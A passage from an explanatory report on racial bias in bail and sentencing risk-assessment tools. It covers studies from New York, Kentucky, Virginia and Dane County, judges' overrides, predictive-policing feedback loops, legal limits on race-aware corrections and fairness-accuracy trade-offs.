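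Court records don't include whether detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so the misconduct rate for each racial group is uncertain. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) calculated the lowest and highest possible rates for New York. If none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, the rate would be 20% for white defendants and 23% for Black defendants. If all of them would have, the rates would be 44% and 54%. Because these ranges overlap, the records alone cannot establish which group has the higher rate.

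### Lenient and strict judges

New York's court schedule helps narrow the ranges. Judges rotate through day and night shifts in the city's courthouses, and most defendants appear shortly after arrest before whichever judge is on duty. Among people who appear in the same courtroom on the same kind of shift in the same month, whether someone gets a lenient or a strict judge is therefore close to random. Arnold and colleagues tested whether lenient judges got different kinds of defendants and found no clear sign that they did.

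No judge releases every defendant, but researchers can estimate the misconduct rate that would result by extrapolating from judges who release most of them. Suppose one judge releases 70% of defendants, and 28% of those released commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90%, and 32% of those released commit misconduct. The misconduct rate rises by 1 percentage point for every 5-point increase in the release rate, so the estimated rate for a judge who released everyone is about 34%. Because the two judges see similar defendants, this estimate applies to all defendants, including those who stayed in jail.

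The study did this with 268 judges and 595,186 cases. Its estimate depends somewhat on the shape of the curve fitted to the judges' results.

| Curve | Misconduct potential, white defendants | Misconduct potential, Black defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 6.2 points |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 7.5 points |
| Local linear (fitted mainly to the most lenient judges) | 34.6% | 43.6% | 9.0 points |

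The researchers tested the method on something they already knew for everyone, the misconduct rate predicted from the recorded facts, and the estimates came close to the true averages. The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. This is plausible because bail judges make no other decision in the case, but nobody can test it directly.

These estimates let the researchers compare how judges treated defendants with the same potential. Judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants who came before the same courts at similar times. At least 4.2 points of that gap remained between defendants with equal potential. The finding does not depend much on the choice of curve. If the rate for white defendants is 34.6%, the rate for Black defendants would have to be 51.6% for the remaining gap to disappear.

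### The gap in New York's scores

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) applied the same method to a machine learning model instead of judges. They trained it on released defendants' charges and criminal histories, leaving out race, ethnicity and gender, and set it to recommend release for 73% of defendants, the same share that judges released. The model recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among people with the same misconduct potential, the gap was 7.9 points, or 76% of the total (77% in the 2020 working paper). A simpler model, inspired by a widely used pretrial tool, had a gap of 6.7 points.

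The published estimates imply that, among people who would miss court or be rearrested, the model recommended release for 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. Among people who would do neither, the figures were about 85% and 83%, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the average gap therefore comes from leniency towards white defendants who would commit misconduct. In Broward County, by contrast, much of the complaint was about false positives.

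The 2025 paper examined average scores. It used a linear model with the 12 inputs and measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome.

| Model | Score gap at equal potential | Change in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, trained on released defendants | 2.5 points | |
| Corrected for missing outcomes | 2.7 points | −12.5% |
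| Corrected for missing outcomes, input gaps removed | 0 | −12.1% |

The conventional model's scores were 2.5 points, or 8%, higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential. The final model is both fairer by Arnold and colleagues' measure and more accurate, which they call a rare "free lunch." The gain in accuracy comes entirely from estimating the missing outcomes, and removing the input gaps slightly reduces it. A court could therefore improve accuracy by estimating the missing outcomes alone, without closing the racial gap.

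Correcting for the missing outcomes left that gap about the same size, so they explain almost none of it. In the 2021 study, using only released defendants would have made the measured gap 1.2 points smaller. In New York, selective labels are therefore mainly a problem for accuracy.

### Accurate records can produce the same gap

A calibrated score leaves a gap between people with the same outcome when base rates differ, so the 76% figure can't be read as the share of the disparity in the model's recommendations caused by biased records. In the earlier example of a calibrated score with only two values, flagging everyone who scores 0.8 would flag 50% of one group and 25% of the other. Even if every record were perfect, about 17 points of that 25-point gap, or 67%, would remain after comparing people with the same outcome.

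The weaker a tool's predictions, the less the gap shrinks when we compare people with the same potential. If the tool gave everyone their group's base rate, the gap would not shrink at all.

The New York figures also look different by the standard Northpointe preferred. The conventional model's average score was 31% for white defendants and 34% for Black defendants. The 2022 study's main estimates of the true rates, from a slightly larger set of the same cases, were 35% and 44%. If those estimates are right, the model underestimated both groups' risk, and Black defendants' risk by more, so the same model can favour Black defendants by this standard while discriminating against them by another.

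Their measure also takes misconduct, which includes rearrest, as given. Arnold and colleagues say in the 2022 paper that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could account for some of the difference in misconduct potential. If it does, the measured gap is too small, as it was when Zilka and colleagues matched people on arrests. For reported violence, the measured gap could instead be too large.

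Rearrest is an odd outcome to measure in New York, because during the study period the law there required bail judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The score gap was 1.1 points when the researchers counted only missed court dates and 2.4 points when they counted only rearrests. The two figures are not fully comparable, since one outcome may be more common than the other, but a gap remains even for missed court dates, the outcome that police influence least.

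The New York results are strong evidence that criminal records and other inputs carry a racial gap into the scores, but much weaker evidence about whether that gap comes from unequal policing or a real difference in risk.

### When biased decisions do not carry over

*Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) proved that a model trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias, although many people assume it will repeat it. Which one happens depends on whether the bias affects the label or only determines whose outcomes are in the data.

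Their main example is a police search for contraband. It involves 100 Black and 100 white pedestrians whose recorded facts are the same apart from race. In each group, 20 people act suspiciously, and 10 of them carry contraband. Of the other 80, 4 do. The true rate is therefore 14% in both groups. Biased officers search every Black pedestrian but only the white pedestrians who act suspiciously, and the records don't show who acted suspiciously. A developer could train a model on these searches in three ways.

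| What the model predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying contraband, among people searched | 50% | 14% |
| Being searched, among everyone | 20% | 100% |
| Being searched and carrying contraband, among everyone | 10% | 14% |

In the first row, the officers' bias makes Black pedestrians look safer than white ones, because the white people in the data are all suspicious cases, while the Black people include many whom an unbiased officer would have ignored. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In the other two rows, the model inherits the officers' bias because the label depends on whom they chose to search.

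They tested the theory on New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, with more than 350,000 searches. They deleted the results of some searches to imitate officers with different amounts of bias. As the simulated bias against Black pedestrians grew, a model trained on the remaining search results put fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while models trained on either of the other labels put more there.

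Similarly, if judges demand stronger evidence of safety before releasing a Black defendant on bail, the Black defendants they release will be safer than Black defendants in general. A model trained on those released will underestimate the risk of Black defendants as a group. New York's figures fit this pattern. Among released defendants, 27% of white and 34% of Black defendants committed misconduct, about 7 and 10 percentage points below the main estimates for all white and all Black defendants. Recording detained people as having no new arrest would push scores in the same direction, because time in jail would count as good behaviour.

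Biased detention is therefore unlikely to explain Black defendants' higher scores, unless a developer trains a tool to copy judges' decisions. But Rambachan and Roth's result assumes that the outcome is measured without bias, which is more reasonable for contraband found in a search than for rearrest. Their main proof also lets the model use race. If it cannot, and the other inputs do not reveal race, biased detention could raise or lower Black defendants' scores. They also study only who enters the data, not whether past policing has inflated the criminal histories used as inputs.

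### Feedback from patrols to records

Bias can also grow over time if decisions create the data for later decisions. The best-known studies of this concern predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen so that police can patrol there. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a published algorithm from the company PredPol on drug crime records from Oakland, California. They estimated from a national health survey that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and about equally common among racial groups. But the algorithm would have had police target Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

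They then simulated feedback by assuming that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Those extra crimes went into the next day's data, and the algorithm's forecasts for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for other areas. The study also assumed that drug crime happens in proportion to the number of users living in an area. In published answers to critics, Lum defended this second assumption on the grounds that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. PredPol's defenders objected that the company did not forecast drug crime, and The Markup (2021), a news organisation, noted that the study did not examine any predictions police had actually received.

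Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained the effect mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their model, a single officer chooses between two neighbourhoods each day by drawing a ball from an urn. Each ball stands for a past recorded crime, and its colour shows the neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn, which makes a return visit more likely.

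If an officer has a 10% chance of finding crime in one neighbourhood and an 11% chance in another, the model eventually sends the officer only to the second. If the chances are equal, the long-run split is random and depends on the model's starting counts for each neighbourhood. Adding crimes reported by residents reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding more of the crimes recorded in places that police visit often. Suppose officers spend 90 of 100 days in neighbourhood A and 10 in B, and find crime on 10% of days in each. They record nine crimes in A and one in B. Keeping 10% of A's crimes and 90% of B's leaves an average of 0.9 for each, matching their equal crime rates. This works if police find crimes at the true rate wherever they go, but may fail if they overlook some crimes in one neighbourhood.

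These results do not carry over directly to bail. A patrol forecast can update every day, but developers revise the weights of a pretrial tool much less often. People in jail also can't be arrested in the community, so detaining someone does not immediately produce evidence that would justify detaining them again. A feedback loop through the tool's inputs is more plausible. A defendant who pleads guilty to get out of jail sooner leaves with a conviction that raises their score at the next arrest. Laufer's findings on incarceration and later convictions in Philadelphia suggest another route. Neither route is evidence of the runaway growth in Ensign and colleagues' model.

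### Removing the input gaps

Arnold and colleagues' repair adjusts the inputs before training. The developer estimates the gap in each input, subtracts it from that input for every Black defendant, and refits the weights. In the two-input example, the gap for felony convictions is 0.10, so the input becomes 0.90 instead of 1 for a Black defendant with a conviction, and −0.10 instead of 0 for one without. Among people with the same potential, the adjusted inputs no longer differ by race on average, so neither does any weighted sum of them.

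A more common adjustment removes the whole racial difference in each input. Arnold and colleagues remove less, leaving in the part associated with a difference in misconduct potential.

A developer can also reach a gap of zero by subtracting the average gap from Black defendants' final scores, or by choosing weights whose effects on the gap cancel out. In New York, all three methods were about equally accurate. They also worked fairly well without the estimates from lenient judges. When the researchers built the models from released defendants alone, the remaining gaps were between 0.2 and 0.4 points and not statistically significant. A county whose judges do not rotate could still remove most of the gap, though it would lose the gain in accuracy.

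The repair does not correct bias in the outcome itself, such as unequal chances of arrest for the same crime.

### The legal problem with using race

The repair gives different scores to people with the same record. In the example, a white defendant under 40 with a felony conviction scores 0.35. With the inputs adjusted and the weights unchanged, a Black defendant with the same age and record scores 0.335. If a court sets its detention threshold between those scores, the court will detain the white defendant and release the Black one.

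US discrimination law makes this correction hard to defend. It forbids disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating people differently by race. Under some statutes, a neutral rule can also be illegal for its disparate impact, if it harms one group without a good enough reason. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the requirement had little to do with job performance and shut out most Black employees. Arnold and colleagues consider the legal standing of their algorithms unclear. A conventional score's racial gap may expose it to a disparate impact claim, but using race to remove that gap may lead to a disparate treatment claim.

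Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, argue that courts should rethink equal protection doctrine. They found that nearly all commonly used tools include inputs correlated with race, and that in New York those inputs unfairly disadvantage Black defendants. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, in the *California Law Review*, argues that current law is less strict than many scholars assume, because some steps that consider race to reduce bias do not count as discrimination.

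The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions, *Students for Fair Admissions*, has probably made it legally riskier to correct risk scores for racial bias. *Proxy Discrimination In Public Contracting* (Somin and Wilcox, 2025), a paper from a group that opposes racial preferences, predicts that the decision will bring closer scrutiny of government contracting programmes. It also argues that governments are not allowed to get around the rules by choosing neutral-looking criteria for their racial effect. No court has to follow that argument, but someone challenging a corrected bail score could make a similar one.

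Choosing weights that cancel the gap may be easier to defend, because each person's score can be calculated without using their race. In the example, the gap disappears if a felony conviction adds 0.05 instead of 0.20 and being over 40 still subtracts 0.10. Two people with the same record then get the same score. But the developer still uses racial data to pick the weights, and a tool that gives felony convictions so little weight may predict less accurately.

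A county can start by measuring how much each input contributes to the racial gap and checking the records behind the largest contributions, which changes nobody's score. Suppose old convictions for drug possession contribute the most, and local evidence shows that police enforced drug laws unequally. The county would then have a reason to drop those convictions for defendants of every race, because they are poor evidence of whether someone will return to court or commit a violent crime.

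## How judges and courts use the scores

Courts could still treat racial groups unequally even if the records were corrected. The score threshold, the action attached to each risk level and the judge's overrides can each create a racial gap or widen an existing one.

Suppose a tool rates 70% of Black defendants and 70% of white defendants as low risk. The court's policy is to release low-risk defendants and detain the rest, but judges can override it. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 defendants of each race.

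| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated low risk | 700 | 700 |
| Low risk but detained | 140 (20%) | 70 (10%) |
| Rated high risk | 300 | 300 |
| High risk but released | 30 (10%) | 60 (20%) |
| Total detained | 410 | 310 |

Judges detain 41% of Black defendants and 31% of white defendants, but would detain 30% of each group if they always followed the policy. The gap comes entirely from their overrides, so an audit of the scores alone would miss it.

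A racial gap can also arise even when every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose judges in one county release 60% of low-risk defendants without money bail, and judges in another release 30%. The first county has 900 white and 100 Black low-risk defendants, and the second has 100 white and 300 Black ones. Across the two counties, 57% of the white defendants are released without money bail, compared with 37.5% of the Black defendants.

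Like judges, pretrial officers (the staff who assess defendants for the court) override recommendations. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, traces the officers' overrides to personal, professional and organisational pressures.

### Kentucky's 2011 rule

In Kentucky, a pretrial officer phones a judge within 24 hours of an arrested person's arrival at the jail and describes the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge sets bail within a few minutes. Officers could choose whether to mention the defendant's risk level until 8 June 2011, when a new law required them to report it. The law also recommended release without money bail, or "lenient bail", for all defendants with a low or moderate score, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

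The legislature set a threshold that recommended lenient bail far more often than judges had been granting it. About 90% of cases had a low or moderate score, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. According to Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), the law would have had to recommend lenient bail for scores below 4, instead of below 14, to match existing practice.

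The threshold also affected the racial gap in recommendations. White defendants were 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be rated low risk, but only 3.3 points more likely to get the lenient bail recommendation, because the law also covered moderate scores. If the legislature had recommended lenient bail only for low scores, the same formula would have produced a gap three times as large.

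Albright used the law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Most courts introduce both at once, but Kentucky's formula stayed the same from March 2011 to June 2013, and judges could already ask for the risk level. If judges use recommendations only as information about a defendant's risk, the law should have changed very little.

Across about 131,000 cases, the rate of lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, the comparison group. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law.

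Albright also compared defendants who scored 13, just below the cutoff, with those who scored 14, just above it. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cutoff. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because the label changes from "moderate" to "high" at the same place. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation itself.

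This figure may be slightly too high, because the law also made judges hear risk levels that some of them had been ignoring. To check, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate scores, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The jump there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had used the risk levels in about 80% of cases. The recommendation's effect, R, is then:

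R = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

Here L is the effect of being labelled moderate instead of high, which Albright estimates at 0 to 8.1 percentage points. R, the effect of the recommendation, is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges granted lenient bail to 16% of defendants just above the cutoff, so the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail near the cutoff by roughly 30% to 40%. These figures are imprecise because there are less than three months of data from before the law.

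Albright thinks the recommendation worked by protecting judges from blame. Kentucky elects its judges, and a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the legislature recommended it. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, which supports this explanation because judges already knew these defendants were low risk. But the same rise could have occurred if judges felt they should respect the legislature's wishes.

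Lenient bail does not always change whether a defendant is released. A defendant who can afford money bail gets out either way, and one who is released on one charge may still be held on another. The economist Megan Stevenson, who first studied the law in 2018, found only a small rise in releases.

### Unequal benefits at the same score

Black defendants gained less from Kentucky's law. Albright (2024), in an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation raised the share of defendants getting lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants and 9.4 among Black defendants. Before the law, judges had granted lenient bail to the two groups at nearly equal rates, about 31% and 30%. Afterwards, the rates differed by about 10 points among people with low or moderate scores, and a gap appeared even between Black and white defendants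 with identical scores.

Black defendants also had higher scores on average, 6.4 compared with 5.3, but this accounts for only part of the gap in lenient bail. If the recommendation alone had decided bail, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. The actual difference was 9.3 percentage points.

Most of the unequal effect came from differences between judges, as in the two-county example. When Albright's analysis allowed each judge's response to the law to differ, the racial difference in the law's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher than another's typically responded 4.1 points less to the law.

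Nobody has established why. Judges in more racially mixed counties may expect less political protection from following the recommendation, or their experience or the competitiveness of their elections may differ. Stevenson found a similar pattern in releases, but the change in racial disparities disappeared once she allowed for different trends across the state's courts.

The 2025 version of Albright's paper leaves out the racial analysis and uses race only as a control variable. This omission is not a retraction, and Stevenson's findings support the regional explanation. But the estimates of 17.5 and 9.4 points appear only in the earlier version, so they deserve less confidence than the overall effect. If they are right, the law made Black defendants better off but left them further behind white defendants.

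### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia wanted its sentencing tool to help keep the least risky 25% of eligible non-violent offenders out of jail or prison. In July 2002, the state began scoring people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud. The tool predicts a new felony conviction within three years. If the score is low enough, a box is ticked on the front of the sentencing form to recommend an alternative punishment, such as probation.

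Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants for whom the state's guidelines recommended the same sentence. Past incarceration, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to the racial gap in scores.

To check whether judges used the tool, Stevenson and Doleac first compared people just below and just above the cutoff. Those just below, who got the recommendation, were 6 percentage points less likely to be jailed or imprisoned, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases where the tool made one.

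The tool did not reduce incarceration of eligible defendants, judging by a comparison with ineligible defendants before and after July 2002. Judges became more lenient towards people with low scores and stricter towards people with high scores, and the changes cancelled out. A separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the recommended sentence, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24%, probably because judges felt safer giving shorter sentences to people without a high score.

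Stevenson and Doleac measured how much the tool changed Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. They found no detectable change statewide, although their data could not rule out a relative increase of up to 12% in the length of Black defendants' sentences. Black defendants had higher scores, but judges were already sentencing them more harshly without the tool, so using the scores did not necessarily widen the disparity.

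Racial gaps grew in the courts that seemed to rely on the tool most. Stevenson and Doleac identified these courts by how sharply sentences changed at the cutoff. There, the tool increased Black defendants' sentences by about 17% relative to those of white defendants. It also increased Black defendants' chance of incarceration by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants, but the evidence for that is weaker.

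Higher scores explain part of this increase, and overrides explain another part. Statewide, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare a Black defendant with a high score from jail than a white defendant with a similar score and recommended sentence. Among people with low scores, the racial difference was not statistically significant. Stevenson and Doleac find the result for the most responsive courts concerning, but they warn that judges in those courts may differ from others in more ways than their use of the tool.

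They also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. In this simulation, everyone below the cutoff avoided jail, and everyone above it got a sentence based only on their score and the guidelines. Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to that of white defendants. The increase was smaller and not statistically significant when low-risk people who would otherwise have faced prison got 6 or 12 months in jail instead of no jail. The same racial gap in scores does less harm when low and high scores lead to similar sentences.

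The effect on young people was much larger. If judges had fully followed the tool, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with an actual rise of 4. The tool adds 13 points to the score of anyone under 30, more than it adds for five previous incarcerations. Judges often ignored these added points, probably because they consider young people less blameworthy. Their overrides protected young defendants, although overrides sometimes hurt Black defendants.

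The abstract of the 2024 journal version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac) omits the racial findings and focuses on a trade-off in which strict compliance with the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. The 2019 abstract reported that racial disparities "might have increased slightly" under full compliance. Both versions report that judges' discretion limited the tool's effects and that the tool brought no detectable gain in public safety.

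Virginia's judges also seem to have relied on the tool less over time. The change in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and the share of low-risk defendants whom judges kept out of jail fell from 45–50% to 35–40% by 2017. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* found that use of the tool varied widely and that judges were divided about it. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of the judges said they always or almost always considered the score, and 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience.

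### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Kentucky and Virginia introduced their rules for everyone at once, so researchers had to find comparison groups afterwards. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial in which judges received the PSA's scores and recommendation for only some bail hearings. The judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant go home without depositing money. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including those the judges never saw.

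| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and PSA agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge chose cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation made judges slightly more likely to agree with it. They departed from it in about 25% of cases when they had seen it, compared with 30% when they had not. When they disagreed, the recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision about 70% of the time. Seeing the recommendation hardly changed how often judges required cash bail.

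To measure how accurate judges' decisions are, researchers would need to know how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment lets them compare the two groups of hearings without knowing this. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, of whom the same unknown number, u, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Judges without the PSA give signature bonds to 75 people, and 60 of them stay out of trouble. These judges make 15 mistakes by being too lenient and u − 60 by being too strict, for a total of u − 45. Judges with the PSA also give signature bonds to 75 people, but 62 stay out of trouble, so they make 13 lenient mistakes and u − 62 strict ones, for a total of u − 49. Judges with the PSA therefore make four fewer mistakes, whatever the value of u.

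In the trial, the PSA did not significantly reduce the judges' mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that if the county had followed the PSA automatically, it would have made significantly more mistakes than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who did not need it.

The researchers also tested a large language model as the decision-maker, and it did worse than the judges. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the result may not hold for them. But better prediction would not remove the need to choose a threshold, and that choice can be hard to see when a model gives only a decision.

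In an earlier analysis of the trial's data, Imai and colleagues found that the PSA had no substantial effect on racial differences in the judges' decisions. The trial covered about 1,900 cases from one county, so it could have missed a small effect, but its results do not support the idea that showing judges the PSA greatly widens racial gaps.

### When overriding helps

Judges sometimes have information that a formula leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of a defendant who expresses remorse and one who has a gang tattoo. But judges can also be influenced by their own tiredness or a defendant's manner, which may have little to do with risk. Overriding the scores improves predictions only if the useful information outweighs the distractions.

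Most judges apparently don't improve on the algorithm's recommendations by overriding them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The study also found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, even though that arrest had no bearing on the person in court.

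The judges in that study were supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so it is reasonable to assess their overrides by how well the judges predicted misconduct. The same test would be unfair to a Virginia judge who gives a 20-year-old a shorter sentence because of the defendant's age, since that judge may agree that the defendant is high risk but think a long sentence is undeserved.

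Dane County's judges did better than the PSA, which seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues. Part of the explanation may be that the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judges required it in about 25%. If few people miss court or commit violent crimes, a stricter rule will make more mistakes even if its scores rank people well. A county could reduce those mistakes by changing which scores lead to cash bail, without changing the PSA's formula.

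*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) suggests that people may use the same advice differently depending on a defendant's race. In the experiment, online participants predicted defendants' risk with and without a risk-assessment tool. The tool tended to raise their predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. Even when participants could see the tool's advice, they predicted less accurately than the tool did. They were not judges and their answers did not affect real defendants, so the study is better evidence that people can use advice this way than that judges do so in court.

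In their review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The 30% to 40% increase Albright found is consistent with this, because the starting rate was low and the increase amounts to only 5 or 6 people in every 100 near the cutoff. The reviewers also find that judges often override recommendations, and that there is little evidence about when this makes decisions better or worse.

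### Courts without a tool

Without a tool, judges still have to estimate risk, and their decisions can also be unequal, as Arnold and colleagues found in New York. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), bail hearings last two to five minutes, and judges in large urban courts with heavy caseloads often reproduce racial and economic inequalities. Judges who use a tool should therefore be compared with judges who don't, rather than with a perfectly fair court.

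The best-known case for algorithms is a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. They trained a model on New York City bail cases to predict which defendants would get into trouble if released. To avoid guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, they checked which of the defendants released by lenient judges the model would have detained. This let them compare the model with stricter judges who detained the same share.

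The simulation suggested that following the model could reduce the jail population by 42% without increasing crime, or reduce crime by about 24% without jailing more people. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time. These results suggest that judges often detain people who are less risky than some of those they release.

But the simulation replaced the judges' decisions with the model's, while real judges receive the scores only as advice. This difference mattered in Virginia, where judges kept young people out of jail despite their high scores and the expected fall in crime did not follow. Kleinberg and colleagues' figures are therefore better seen as an estimate of what an algorithm could do if judges followed it than as a forecast of what will happen when a court adopts one.

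A tool can also affect how judges see a defendant. Stevenson and Doleac cite an experiment in which practising judges sentenced hypothetical defendants. Risk information widened the gap between sentences for poorer and richer defendants, possibly because it brought negative stereotypes about poor people to mind. Adopting a tool could therefore increase inequality in a court's decisions, even if the scores are more consistent than the judges' own estimates.

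### What courts can change

A legislature can change decisions by rewriting the recommendations, without collecting new data or rebuilding a model. Albright cites a study of US immigration authorities, who released about half as many people after their software stopped recommending release. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not account for the whole drop. Legislators should decide how many people they want courts to release, set the threshold accordingly, and calculate the racial gap that would result if every judge complied. For Kentucky, the calculated gap would have been much smaller with the cutoff at 14 points than at 6.

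Stricter limits on overrides would have different effects in different places. In Kentucky, full compliance would have reduced the racial gap in lenient bail from 9.3 to 3.3 percentage points and made lenient bail far more common for everyone. In Virginia, it might have widened the racial gap and would have sent many more young people to jail. In Dane County, it would have increased the use of cash bail from about 25% to 36% of cases. A court should run this kind of simulation on its own cases before making recommendations binding.

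A more modest rule would let judges override the recommendation but require a specific written reason, with another judge reviewing a sample of the reasons. Saying "flight risk" on the phone is too easy to be much of a check. Virginia asks judges to explain sentences outside the guidelines, but a judge can ignore the recommendation for an alternative punishment, stay within the guidelines and not have to explain anything. Courts should ask for reasons for lenient overrides as well as harsh ones, because lenient overrides can also favour white defendants. They should keep the form short, or judges may follow bad advice to avoid paperwork.

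There is less evidence for training. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that training and reminders may explain why Virginia's tool had its largest effect in the first two years, but they could not rule out that the tool's novelty wore off or that judges decided it wasn't useful. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges cannot tell when overriding the tool will help, and general lessons about bias may not address that problem. A court could give judges regular feedback on what happened to the people they released against the tool's advice. To assess the people they detained, it would need a method like the one used in New York. The court should test whether the feedback improves decisions before relying on it.

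Tracking decisions by race is the reform that courts can most easily justify now. It does not change anyone's score, and without it a court cannot tell whether its overrides are creating a racial gap. Virginia's sentencing commission kept detailed records of scores and sentences, but the data it gave Stevenson and Doleac did not include race, so they had to match the cases to court records that someone else had collected from a public website. Courts should record the defendant's race together with the recommendation, whether the judge saw it, and the decision.

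A court should compare Black and white defendants with the same score, both before the same judge and across the whole state. Many judges will see too few cases for a reliable individual estimate, so the court may have to combine several years of data. If one judge overrides the score's recommendation more often for Black defendants, the court can review that judge's cases. If judges in one county override it more often for everyone, as seems to have happened in parts of Kentucky, reviewing individual judges for racial bias will not close the statewide gap, and the state would have to find out why that county is stricter.

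## Whether correcting the scores costs accuracy

Courts and developers often resist changing the scores because they expect the predictions to get worse. Checking whether they do is also a way to test explanations for the racial gap. If Black defendants' higher scores reflect a real difference in risk, flagging defendants of each race at the same rate should lead to more crime or more needless detention. If the gap comes from a faulty label or faulty records, equal rates may not increase either one.

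Researchers usually measure accuracy against the same arrest records that may be at fault. In the earlier example, two groups offend equally but face different policing. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and each person in the riskier half has a 50% chance of committing a crime. That person's chance of arrest is 25% in group A and 35% in group B. The court has room to detain 500 people.

| Who the court detains | Would have had a new arrest | Would have committed a crime |
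|---|---|---|
| 500 higher-risk people from group B | 175 | 250 |
| 250 higher-risk people from each group | 150 | 250 |

Detaining equal numbers from each group makes detention 14% less effective when measured by arrests, but no less effective when measured by crime. If police caught the same share of offenders in both groups, however, the arrest figures would look the same and the 14% loss would be real. Since arrest records would show a loss in either case, its size means little without evidence about whether arrests reflect crime equally well in both groups.

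### The cost of equal rates in Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, treated fairness as a constraint on an optimisation problem. The court looks for the detention rule that maximises:

E[Y × d] − c × E[d]

Y is 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released and 0 otherwise, d is 1 if the rule detains that person and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all defendants. The first term counts the violent crimes that detention prevents. The second counts the people detained, and c is the harm of one detention, measured in crimes.

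Detaining someone whose chance of a violent crime is p adds p − c to the total on average. The total is therefore highest when the court detains everyone whose p is above c and nobody else, which is the single-threshold rule described earlier. The formula treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful, and it leaves out long-term effects.

The researchers then looked for the best rule under each of three constraints. Statistical parity requires equal detention rates for each race. Predictive equality is their name for equal false positive rates. Conditional statistical parity requires equal detention rates among people who are alike in some relevant way, here a similar number of prior convictions. They proved that under each constraint the best rule still detains the riskiest people first, but with different thresholds for different races.

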